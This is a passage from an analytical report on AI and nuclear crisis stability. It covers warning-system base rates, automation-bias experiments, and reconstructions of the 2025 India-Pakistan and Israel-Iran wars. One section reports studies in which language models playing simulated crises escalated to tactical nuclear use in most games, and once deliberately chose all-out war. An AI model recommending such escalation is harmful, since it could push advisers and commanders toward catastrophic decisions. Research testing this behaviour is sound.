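Faster warning gives leaders more time to decide, which is the most direct answer to the argument about haste. Suppose a missile takes eight minutes to arrive, staff need four minutes to confirm the attack, and an order takes two minutes to reach the launchers. Leaders then have two minutes to decide. If software confirms the attack in one minute, they have five. The technology that shortens an attacker's targeting cycle can therefore also give a defender more time, provided that the defender uses it for warning and does not use the saved minutes to fire sooner.

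Early warning has to be reliable, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews the debate over whether AI would make it more so. Optimists expect it to, because AI can process so much data quickly. Pessimists reply that warning systems have produced false alarms before, and that developers would have to train AI on simulated attacks because there is too little real data on nuclear attacks.

Because real attacks are rare, most of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly reports one in 1,000 as an attack, while a real attack comes once in 50 years and the detector catches 99 per cent of them. It will raise about one false alarm a year and 0.02 true ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms will be real. Cutting the false alarms by a factor of ten raises this to about 17 per cent, and officers would still need a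 second source before they believed an alarm. In a crisis an attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be real, but that is also when a false one does most harm.

In 1983, when his system reported incoming American missiles, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz uses the case to argue for keeping people in the process. He thinks most governments will do so without being told, because armed forces test critical systems and want them to work, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices over nuclear use. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed with China in 2024 that humans should control such decisions. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have made explicit commitments of this kind. The Soviet Union built Perimeter,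 which by most accounts could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

The deeper objection is that stability depends on whether enough weapons would survive to retaliate, and AI has done little to change whether they would. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track and hit all the launchers at once, and that enough could go wrong to make most leaders hesitate. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines might even strengthen a small nuclear force by keeping some of its weapons away from their bases for months.

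This case is weaker for regional powers, and Horowitz names Pakistan among the states that might find automation tempting. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can lead to a faster defeat as well as a faster victory. A small state that expects to lose quickly gets little reassurance from the argument that its enemy would probably hesitate.

### Testing how people take advice from software

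Several of these arguments depend on how far people trust machines, which researchers can test. Automation bias is trusting software too much, and algorithm aversion is rejecting software that deserves more trust. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two attacks on friendly aircraft, which killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct information from their own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

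For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an answer, and participants could keep their choice or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

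People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in software. A two-day course for officers could therefore be worse than none, although a one-time survey cannot show how training changes people.

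The experiment shows more about when people defer than about when deferring is a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university.

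| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI's advice was right, as a share of the rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the best measure of automation bias because it excludes rounds in which the advice was right and adjusts for how well people did in practice. On that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow the machine when it was wrong. Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well the adviser had been tested, whether it was a human or an AI.

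The last row is doubtful evidence for the strong algorithm aversion that Kahn and colleagues see in both groups. They describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, and the published table has 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI had already agreed, where keeping a correct answer does not show aversion.

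The result applies only partly to real officers. The cadets were about 22, sat at a screen with no enemy, and could check the adviser against a guide. Fewer than half of those invited took part, for a small bonus in their course marks. The cadets also had little time to get used to the adviser. Kahn and colleagues cite reviews showing that people make more errors of this kind with software that is consistently accurate, because they stop checking. An officer who has seen a program find 200 real launchers in a row may check the next one less carefully.

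The design could test whether people accepted a wrong answer, but not whether they failed to notice something the software omitted. The second error is worse in a disarming strike, because launchers missing from the target list can be used to retaliate, and staff cannot find them by reviewing the list.

Rules matter as much as the psychology of the people following them. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation orders its staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the mistakes come from the commanders who wrote the order. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each target Lavender suggested were probably wrong, and that the problem was the confidence level commanders accepted. Under either explanation, well-trained reviewers would have prevented few of the errors, because the procedure left them little to decide.

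### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

A state that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge and no prisoner to recover, so it may find it easier not to respond. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones* by putting national security professionals through crisis scenarios that differed in whether the enemy had shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint. A separate survey experiment supported the finding. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

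Wargames are a better guide than a public survey because the players do this kind of work for a living. But the players cannot lose an election or a war, and a staged crisis is over within hours. Restraint after the loss of a drone also depends on what the drone was doing. A government might tolerate losing one that was watching a border, but losing one that was following its rival's launchers would leave it unable to track them when it most needed to.

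Altmann and Sauer draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact, that drones put no crews at risk. They argue that leaders use drones where they would have hesitated to send a pilot, and they cite other wargames that support this. Both findings can be true, since drones may make the first incursion more likely and the response to a shootdown milder. The net effect on a crisis depends on how many more incursions there are. A state attacked by drones also weighs its own deaths when deciding how to respond, even if the attacker lost no one.

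### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models for staff work, and researchers have asked how such models would behave if they made the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Every player was a model, so the study cannot show whether people would have been more careful, although SIPRI describes it as a comparison with human participants.

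*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and OpenAI's models of the time played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their overall patterns of choices were similar, but they differed on particular actions, including how much force to use. Telling the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. That is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting an enemy, because the opposing leader's character is often what a government most needs to judge.

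These models are several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and more recent Claude and Gemini models in simulated nuclear crises and scored each move on a scale that ended at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which two of the models reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% |
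| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 86% | 79% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 games for each model, so each game accounts for about seven points, and Gemini's 7 per cent is one game. That was the only time any model deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but it had chosen lower levels (950 and 725), which the simulation's built-in random escalation then raised. Claude's moves were consistently high, with a median of about 850, while Gemini's varied much more with the situation.

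Newer models have therefore not become cautious, at least in games. It is uncertain how well these results predict the advice models would give in a real crisis. A scoring ladder that includes nuclear options encourages players to escalate, a model does not risk losing a city, and small changes in wording can alter its answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which extends such testing to proliferation and arms control, cites research on models' sensitivity to question format. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

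Escalation is more likely to happen when a staff officer asks a model to draft three options for a commander and all three are more forceful than they need to be. The cadets resisted bad advice partly because they could compare a tail shape with a picture. There is no similar check for a recommendation to hit a radar near a nuclear base, and nobody finds out whether it was good advice until the enemy responds.

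## India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other for four days with cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and hundreds of drones. It was the second time that one nuclear-armed state had used air power on another's territory, after a much smaller clash between the same two countries in 2019. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, many of them in shelling along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

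The political scientist Christopher Clary, who had written about India's counterforce options in 2019, reconstructed the fighting within weeks in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). ThePrint's *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire* quotes at length from a later study that the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz wrote for a Swiss think tank. The two accounts differ on several points, and both governments made claims that outside observers have been unable to confirm.

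On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and attacked it 15 days later as punishment. Fear of a surprise attack did not cause the war, so the conflict is more useful as evidence of how the incentive to strike first changed once the fighting had started.

### 7 May: nine sites and at least three aircraft

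Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. Army artillery and drones seem to have hit the seven nearest to Indian-administered Kashmir. The air force used cruise missiles and glide bombs against the other two, the Lashkar-e-Taiba complex at Muridke and the Jaish-e-Mohammed complex at Bahawalpur. India had not hit targets so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war.

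India did not strike Pakistan's armed forces that night, including their radars and anti-aircraft missiles, and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature". Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts India's claim because Pakistan had been expecting an attack and had reportedly been reducing the number of people at likely targets.

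Pakistani fighters, and probably a missile battery on the ground, then fired at Indian aircraft over India. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six. According to Fontanellaz, wreckage photographs confirm at least three losses: a French-made Rafale, a Mirage 2000 and either a MiG-29 or a Su-30. Clary thinks the number may be four. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, later acknowledged losses but called the claim of six "absolutely incorrect".

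Fontanellaz also reports that one Indian formation flew into Pakistani airspace at low altitude before releasing its weapons. Clary found no evidence that any crewed aircraft crossed in either direction, and the Australian Air and Space Power Centre's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* agrees with him.

### 8 and 9 May: drones against radars

On the night of 7 May Pakistan launched more than 300 drones, by Fontanellaz's count, while its fighters fired missiles that home in on radar. Many of the drones were cheap decoys, with armed ones flying among or behind them. They were mainly meant to make Indian crews switch on their radars, so that Pakistani listening equipment could locate the radars. Azerbaijan used old biplanes the same way against Armenia in 2020.

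It did not work well against India, which kept most of its radars off. Two command networks, one air force and one army, combined camera images, signals from the few active radars and reports from civilians. Missile crews could wait until a target was in range, then switch their radars on briefly. Anti-aircraft guns destroyed more than half of the drones, and jamming stopped many others. Walter Ladwig of King's College London points out in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026) that low-flying drones still found gaps along the border of Jammu and Kashmir.

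Pakistan repeated the attack the next night. Fontanellaz puts that wave alone at about 600 drones, while Layton (2025) reports an Indian assessment that Indian forces engaged about 600 in the whole war. Drones that crashed or that nobody shot at may explain some of the difference.

India began its response on the morning of 8 May by sending radar-homing Harpy and Harop loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences, along with target drones that probably served as decoys. Fontanellaz counts eight sites struck that day and four the next, and says images show that at least two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur, were out of action. Clary, writing in May 2025, knew of no commercial satellite images that confirmed damage at either site. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 drones on 8 May and 48 more by midday on 9 May, but admitted that one attack had wounded four soldiers and partly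 damaged equipment. The Open Source Munitions Portal's *OSMP1378* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of weapon debris, tentatively identifies a fragment photographed in Pakistan on 8 May as part of a Harop.

Several Pakistani radar crews also stopped transmitting to avoid attack by the munitions, so Pakistan lost sight of parts of its own airspace during a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

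Pakistan made matters worse by denying, until the last night of the war, that it had launched any drones at India. Most Pakistanis therefore saw India's strikes on Pakistani radars as a new attack rather than a reply. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the military called the strikes "unprovoked" and that the defence minister told Reuters retaliation was "increasingly becoming certain". Even Pakistanis who suspected that India was responding to drones may have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, went well beyond raids on smaller Indian towns.

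### 10 May: air bases and a ceasefire

The third Pakistani wave ran from 8 p.m. on 9 May until 1.30 the next morning. Fontanellaz describes it as the largest, aimed at air bases and the Russian-made S-400 long-range air defence batteries beside them. It included short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, which Pakistan had never before used against India. Clary thinks India intercepted most or all of the missiles, or that they missed.

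Between 2 and 5 a.m. India hit seven sites up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, firing from within its own airspace. The targets included the Nur Khan air base at Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. At about 10 a.m., by Fontanellaz's account, India attacked again, cratering the runways at Sargodha and hitting hangars at Jacobabad and Bholari. The two waves used roughly 50 long-range missiles.

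Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief by about 8 a.m. Pakistani time. According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first tried the hotline to his Indian counterpart at 9.15 a.m. Indian time and got no answer. The two directors spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed a ceasefire at 3.30 p.m. President Trump announced it two hours later as the result of American mediation, while India insists that the two armies negotiated it directly.

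| | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead in the strikes of 7 May | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Clary doubts that many militants were there |
| Indian aircraft lost | Some, number not given | Six | Fontanellaz: at least three. Clary: up to four |
| Pakistani drones | About 600 engaged | Denied until the last night | Fontanellaz: about 900 in the first two waves |
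| Damage to Indian bases | Limited, at four bases | Major, at 15 bases | No meaningful damage in the images Clary examined |
| Damage to Pakistani bases | At least four F-16s, a radar plane and more destroyed on the ground | Radar plane lightly damaged and soon repaired | The analyst Jeffrey Lewis: some damage, but the bases could still operate |

### What India's restraint cost

Ladwig argues that by leaving Pakistan's air defences intact on the first night, India kept its message clear but exposed its aircraft to avoidable risk. An Indian defence attaché said after the war that political limits on hitting military targets caused the losses. Senior commanders deny any political interference, and Fontanellaz suggests that the armed forces may have set the limits themselves. Whoever set them, a planner comparing 7 May with 10 May could easily conclude that India should hit the radars first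 next time.

Several other things went wrong for India on the first night, which makes the comparison less clear. Fontanellaz thinks the Pakistanis were expecting such a raid, whereas the Indians assumed that Pakistan would not fire at aircraft outside its own airspace. Indian intelligence also believed that Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles could fly 150 kilometres, but some flew about 200.

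Pakistani fighters may have kept their radars off and let an Erieye, a radar aircraft well behind them, guide the missiles. Each missile's own radar would have switched on only at the end of its flight, leaving the Indian pilot seconds to react. Loitering munitions could have destroyed some of the ground radars that first detected the Indian formations, but they would not have stopped the Erieye or shortened the missiles' range. Hitting air defences first would probably have saved some of the aircraft, though perhaps not all.

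By 10 May India had changed its tactics as well as its targets. Its aircraft now fired long-range missiles from deep inside India, and its S-400s threatened any Pakistani radar plane that came near the border. India could therefore open the next conflict with another limited strike and protect its pilots by keeping them further back, without attacking any radars. That would use up expensive missiles quickly. Fontanellaz believes India could have kept striking at will only while its missile stocks lasted.

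Ladwig recommends a middle course in which India would suppress only the most threatening radars and batteries at the start. But Pakistan would then see the operation as an attack on its armed forces, not just a raid on militants. Joshua White, a former US official, warns in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) that a military whose air defences are under attack may misread a limited strike as preparation for something larger. Its suspicion could also be correct, since each radar India destroyed on 8 and 9 May made the strikes of 10 May easier.

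White expects Pakistan to respond by mobilising earlier, which could speed up the next crisis. A Pakistani commander who expects to lose his radars in the first hour has a stronger incentive to strike first. India has already struck Muridke and Bahawalpur, the best-known militant sites in Pakistan, and White thinks that after another massacre India may feel it has to attack military or intelligence facilities instead.

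### Evidence that both sides held back

Neither state tried to seize territory, and their armies did not exchange fire along the border south of Kashmir. Their navies manoeuvred but stayed out of the fighting. India announced on 8 May that it was replying "in the same domain, with the same intensity", and Pakistan seems to have kept its larger attack drones and ballistic missiles mostly for the last night. Both sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. Clary concludes that each calibrated its attacks, although each sometimes saw the other's reply as an escalation.

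Writers differ over who deserves credit for containing the crisis. Ladwig describes India's campaign as "bounded punishment", while *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article, calls Pakistan's response measured and proportionate. White doubts both governments' claims that they managed the risks carefully and thinks much of what happened was improvised.

General Chauhan's recollections, from a talk in New Delhi in August 2026, lend White some support. When the air force chief asked whether to strike Sargodha, Chauhan told him to go ahead and choose two more targets. One was Skardu, in the far north, but cloud there led the air force to switch to Bholari, in the far south, according to NDTV's *Weather Saved Pak's Skardu Base During Op Sindoor*. The strike hit a hangar that held at least one Erieye, among the most valuable aircraft Pakistan owned. Theatrum Belli's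 *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a French summary of the Fontanellaz study, adds that India's politicians set the overall aims and left the military to manage escalation.

Chauhan also said that Pakistan had already phoned to ask for talks when he approved the Sargodha strike. According to The Week, an Indian magazine, he explained that India had decided beforehand to always deliver the last strike. Only one side can follow such a rule, because if Pakistan had adopted it too, each ceasefire offer would have been a reason for another round of strikes.

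Fontanellaz writes instead that India attacked at 10 a.m. because it had detected preparations for a Pakistani counterstrike. If so, this attack came closer to pre-emption than any other in the four days. The two accounts are compatible, since India could have wanted to strike last and also feared a counterstrike, but the public evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

Pakistan may have been able to stop partly because it did not know how badly its own attack had gone. Its army chief seems to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire within hours of the last salvo, before anybody could have assessed most of the damage, and Chauhan said Pakistan was still trying to obtain images on 12 May. Its leaders could therefore believe they had hit back hard. Software that assessed the damage within minutes might have corrected that belief and given them a stronger reason to fire again.

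### The 94 per cent claim

On 6 October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, told reporters that AI had helped the army locate Pakistani guns and missile units with 94 per cent accuracy. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes the figure directly. The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* gives it as "more than 94 per cent", and Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent".

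The system learned from 26 years of records. Sahni, quoted by Asianet Newsable, described an archive of radio emissions that also traced where individual vehicles had moved and which units they belonged to. The army combined this with live pictures and signals from drones, radars and satellites to work out where a particular gun or missile unit would be. Twenty-three applications, including one that forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead for long-range artillery, fed a shared picture of the battlefield. Sahni said that people kept control of the decisions.

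The 94 per cent figure is more specific than most official claims about military AI, but it is hard to judge because Sahni did not say how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, how many predictions the army checked or who checked them. It might be the share of Pakistani units that the system found, or the share of its reported locations that were right. The war's best-known strikes are also weak evidence of the system's performance, because they hit militant complexes and air bases, which are fixed sites that can be found without machine learning. The system would have been more useful against guns near the Line of Control, and perhaps for directing loitering munitions towards radars, since Sahni said it tracked Pakistani sensors.

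Suppose the figure means that the system correctly flags 94 per cent of missile launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 94 per cent of other vehicles (its specificity). If it examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, it will flag 94 launchers, miss six, and wrongly flag 594 other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as launchers | 94 | 594 | 688 |
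| Not flagged | 6 | 9,306 | 9,312 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 688 alarms, about 14 per cent, are correct. Most are false because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to one. Accuracy is also misleading when targets are rare, since a program that called all these vehicles harmless would be 99 per cent accurate but would never find a launcher.

The same system would do much better against artillery in a known deployment area. If 2,500 of the 10,000 vehicles were guns or their carriers, it would flag 2,350 of them and 450 other vehicles, so 84 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Sahni's figure could therefore be accurate for the Line of Control but a poor guide to how well India could target Pakistan's nuclear missiles.

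Checking the 688 alarms with a second sensor would remove most of the false ones but miss more launchers. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 88 launchers and 36 other vehicles would remain, so 71 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. But the two checks together would miss about 12 launchers instead of six. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a good decoy may fool both sensors. Without the second check, India would need 688 weapons to attack everything on the list, nearly 14 times as many long-range missiles as it fired on 10 May. Even then six launchers would be left, about as many surviving missiles as Clary and Narang thought would normally deter an Indian leader.

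The archive has a weakness when the target is a missile force. It records where Pakistani units have transmitted and moved over 26 years, mostly in peacetime, but crews who expect war can stop transmitting and drive somewhere they have never been. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, warned in April 2026 that systems trained on historical data could pick out targets that are no longer there.

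The magazine also warns that a strike might hit the wrong kind of unit. Rocket, artillery and missile units can look alike to sensors, and some Pakistani missiles can carry nuclear warheads, so a strike meant for a gun battery might look like an attempt to disarm Pakistan. The risk grows with the number of targets. Even if 94 per cent of the reported locations were right, a list of 50 would contain three errors on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95 per cent if the errors were independent.

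### Kirana Hills

The Kirana Hills are a rocky range about ten kilometres north of the Sargodha air base, and outside reports have long linked them to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. After the strikes of 10 May, many social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear store there and caused a radiation leak. Clary judged the evidence minimal, and at least one of the circulating videos dated from 2015.

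On 12 May Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who had directed India's air operations, thanked a reporter for telling him that Kirana Hills housed a nuclear installation. Northeast Herald's *We have not hit Kirana Hills* quotes him as adding, "And we have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there."

Chauhan returned to the subject in his August 2026 talk, saying that India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha. He said such a munition can circle for about two hours and comes down somewhere if it finds no target. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," he said, offering this as a possible reason for the smoke in pictures that Pakistani media had shown.

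Some Indian outlets reported the crash as fact, and The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) named the model. But Chauhan had inferred the crash from the smoke and cited no debris or tracking data. Pakistan's foreign ministry "categorically" rejected the story and said no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?*. Pakistan's statement about its assets could be true even if Chauhan guessed correctly, because a small warhead landing on a bare hillside would not have compromised any.

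If he did, the incident was an accident in the sense that escalation analysts use, although nothing malfunctioned. Officers chose to search for radars around an air base, and the munition behaved as designed when it ran out of time. Chauhan said that Bharti had "rightly clarified that we did not target Kirana Hills", but Bharti had made the stronger claim that India did not hit them. Bharti may have believed it. Pakistan would have known from the smoke on its own hillside that the claim was false, and would then have had less reason to believe India's next denial.

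### Other strikes near nuclear sites

India deliberately made at least two other kinds of strike close to Pakistan's nuclear organisation. The Nur Khan base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. India knew the area was sensitive, and Bharti stressed to reporters that the district, Chaklala, "is Islamabad". Clary judges that India struck near Pakistan's nuclear organisation but kept some distance from it. He adds that nobody can yet say whether Pakistan understood it that way. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared for its command system.

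Satellite images also show strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases. Sargodha is more worrying because outsiders believe that part of the warhead stockpile is stored there. Ladwig found no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, and Murid is a drone base, so the tunnels may have sheltered aircraft or drones. India has published pictures of most of its targets that night but has said nothing about the tunnels, so Pakistan has to guess why India hit them.

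Pakistan's conventional and nuclear forces are entangled partly because of where they are based. Pakistan keeps fighters, drones and, reportedly, warheads at or near the same bases, which spares it from building and guarding separate ones. An Indian program that ranked air bases by the number of aircraft they launch would put Sargodha near the top without accounting for what else might be there. The two countries agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but a list of installations offers little protection when the target is a nearby runway.

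### False reports

Media in both countries carried many false reports during the four days. Indian television reported that the Indian navy had destroyed Karachi's port and that Pakistan's army chief was under house arrest. At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles and that all of them had landed in Indian Punjab, five in Amritsar. There is no sign that this happened. Clary suggests that the claim may have been a pretext for Pakistan's own missile launches, or that Pakistan may have misread signs of the Indian attack that came within the hour.

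White thinks the Indian rumours could have pushed decision-makers towards harsher action or confused Pakistani planners, but he cautions against exaggerating their effect on military operations. The evidence of any such effect is slight. An Indian journalist close to the government reported that, in a call on the morning of 10 May, Pakistan had raised fears of an imminent attack on Karachi's port. Clary is unsure that the call took place as described, and the Indian warships at sea would have been reason enough for Pakistan to worry without the rumours.

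Most of the fabrications that Clary and White describe required only recycled footage and careless newsrooms, not AI. They would still be a problem for software such as Maven that takes in public posts. In this crisis, such software would have had to separate real sightings from thousands of confident reports of events that never happened.

### What alarmed Washington

On 8 May Vice President J.D. Vance said that the war was "fundamentally none of our business", but by the next day he had changed his mind. CNN reported that the administration had received "alarming intelligence" on the morning of 9 May, Washington time, and at about noon, 9.30 p.m. in India, Vance called Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn that a dramatic escalation was likely.

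India had not yet struck the air bases when Vance called. The New York Times linked the American fears to those strikes, but Clary points out that CNN's timing rules this out. Fontanellaz's timetable complicates this a little, because it puts the start of Pakistan's third wave about an hour or more before the call, and Washington might have seen that wave coming.

Clary considers two explanations for the rapid change in American policy. American satellites may have detected Pakistan preparing to fire conventional ballistic missiles, but he doubts that this alone would have been enough, because the United States had watched many such launches in Ukraine and the Middle East. Or the satellites may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. Such changes had drawn the United States into earlier crises, and Pakistan had sometimes intended the Americans to see them.

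No public evidence confirms that Pakistan began to move or prepare nuclear weapons after losing radars for two days and before India had hit any air bases. Such a change in readiness would be the best evidence from this war for the fear that drives crisis instability. Pakistan's one public nuclear signal came later, at 7.30 a.m. on 10 May, when the military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. Three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled.

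## Israel and Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025, five weeks after India's first strikes on Pakistan, Israel attacked Iran to set back its nuclear programme. It also struck the ballistic missiles Iran would use to retaliate. No regional power had tried to disarm another's missile force with a first strike on this scale. Over the next 12 days, Iranian missiles killed 28 people in Israel, and Israeli strikes killed at least 610 civilians in Iran by the Iranian health ministry's count (Fabian, 2025, *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*).

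### The exchanges of 2024

Iran had fired directly on Israel twice in 2024. In April, after Israel bombed the Iranian embassy in Damascus, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* counts only about nine ballistic missile impacts. Israel's reply included a strike on the radar of an S-300 air-defence battery near Isfahan.

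On 1 October 2024 Iran left out the slow drones and cruise missiles and fired about 200 ballistic missiles, timed so that Israeli crews could not reload between waves. This time 44 or 45 got through, 32 of them at the Nevatim air base. They damaged no aircraft, although one hit an F-35 shelter. *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), a post on the blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, notes that Israel did not try to intercept the second wave at Nevatim, and estimates from the craters that the missiles' typical error was at least 300 to 500 metres.

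Israel struck back later that month. Anonymous officials said it had destroyed Iran's remaining S-300s. There is little hard evidence for this, but most of the S-300 sites were empty afterwards. Israel also hit two early-warning radars near the Iraqi border, so Iran would have less warning of the next attack. Iran's remaining defences were poorly connected. Analysts who studied footage of a command centre near the Natanz nuclear site found that crews had to pass data by hand from the early-warning radars to the missile batteries, which slowed the response to fast or stealthy aircraft.

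The October attack also gave Israel a reason to destroy launchers before they could fire. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* argues that Iran's newer missiles had proved fairly reliable, so Israel could face larger and better-coordinated salvos. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle puts the failure rate in both 2024 attacks at about half. Either way, Israel expected the number of missiles that could reach it to grow from about 2,000 to 8,000 within two years. *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026) says this growth was a major factor in the timing of Israel's attack. The paper was written for JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel.

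The war was therefore preventive rather than pre-emptive. Israel acted because it expected Iran to be stronger later, and these accounts do not suggest that it thought an Iranian attack was imminent. The Washington Post reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had decided in 2024 that a confrontation was inevitable and desirable. Iran seems to have assumed that Israel would not attack while Iran was negotiating with the United States, with the next round of talks due on 15 June.

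### The first hours

The attack began at about 3 a.m. Israeli time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* describes five waves before 6.30, in which some 200 fighters used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets. The strikes hit air defences, missile bases, nuclear sites and scientists' homes. They killed the armed forces' chief of staff, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the commander of the Guards' Aerospace Force, which runs Iran's missiles. They also killed the heads of the Aerospace Force's missile, drone and air-defence commands.

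Many of the Aerospace Force's leaders died together in one bunker. Israeli officials told ProPublica that a fake message had summoned the leaders there. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle reports that Iran's own emergency plan was to gather the staff in that bunker. Both may be true, since a false summons would be more convincing if it matched the plan.

Israel also attacked from inside Iran. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had recruited about 70 commandos in Iran and neighbouring countries, who fired drones and missiles at air-defence batteries and missile launchers. Lorry drivers had unknowingly brought in parts for the weapons. A long-range battery can shoot at an aircraft dozens of kilometres away but has little defence against a small drone launched from nearby. Israeli officials said the commandos had destroyed every battery assigned to them, while Iranian media said the commandos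 had missed and fled without their equipment.

Iran sent drones within hours but fired no ballistic missiles for 16 to 18 hours. Two members of the Guards told the New York Times that the plan had been to fire 1,000 missiles (Parry, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025, *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition*). Iran fired about 200 in its first six waves because strikes on its bases had kept it from moving missiles quickly from storage to launchers. The loss of commanders and communications probably added to the delay. Israeli analysts also credit one of the commando teams, whose strike on a ballistic missile launcher may have led Iran to hold back others for fear of more attacks from inside the country.

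### What AI contributed

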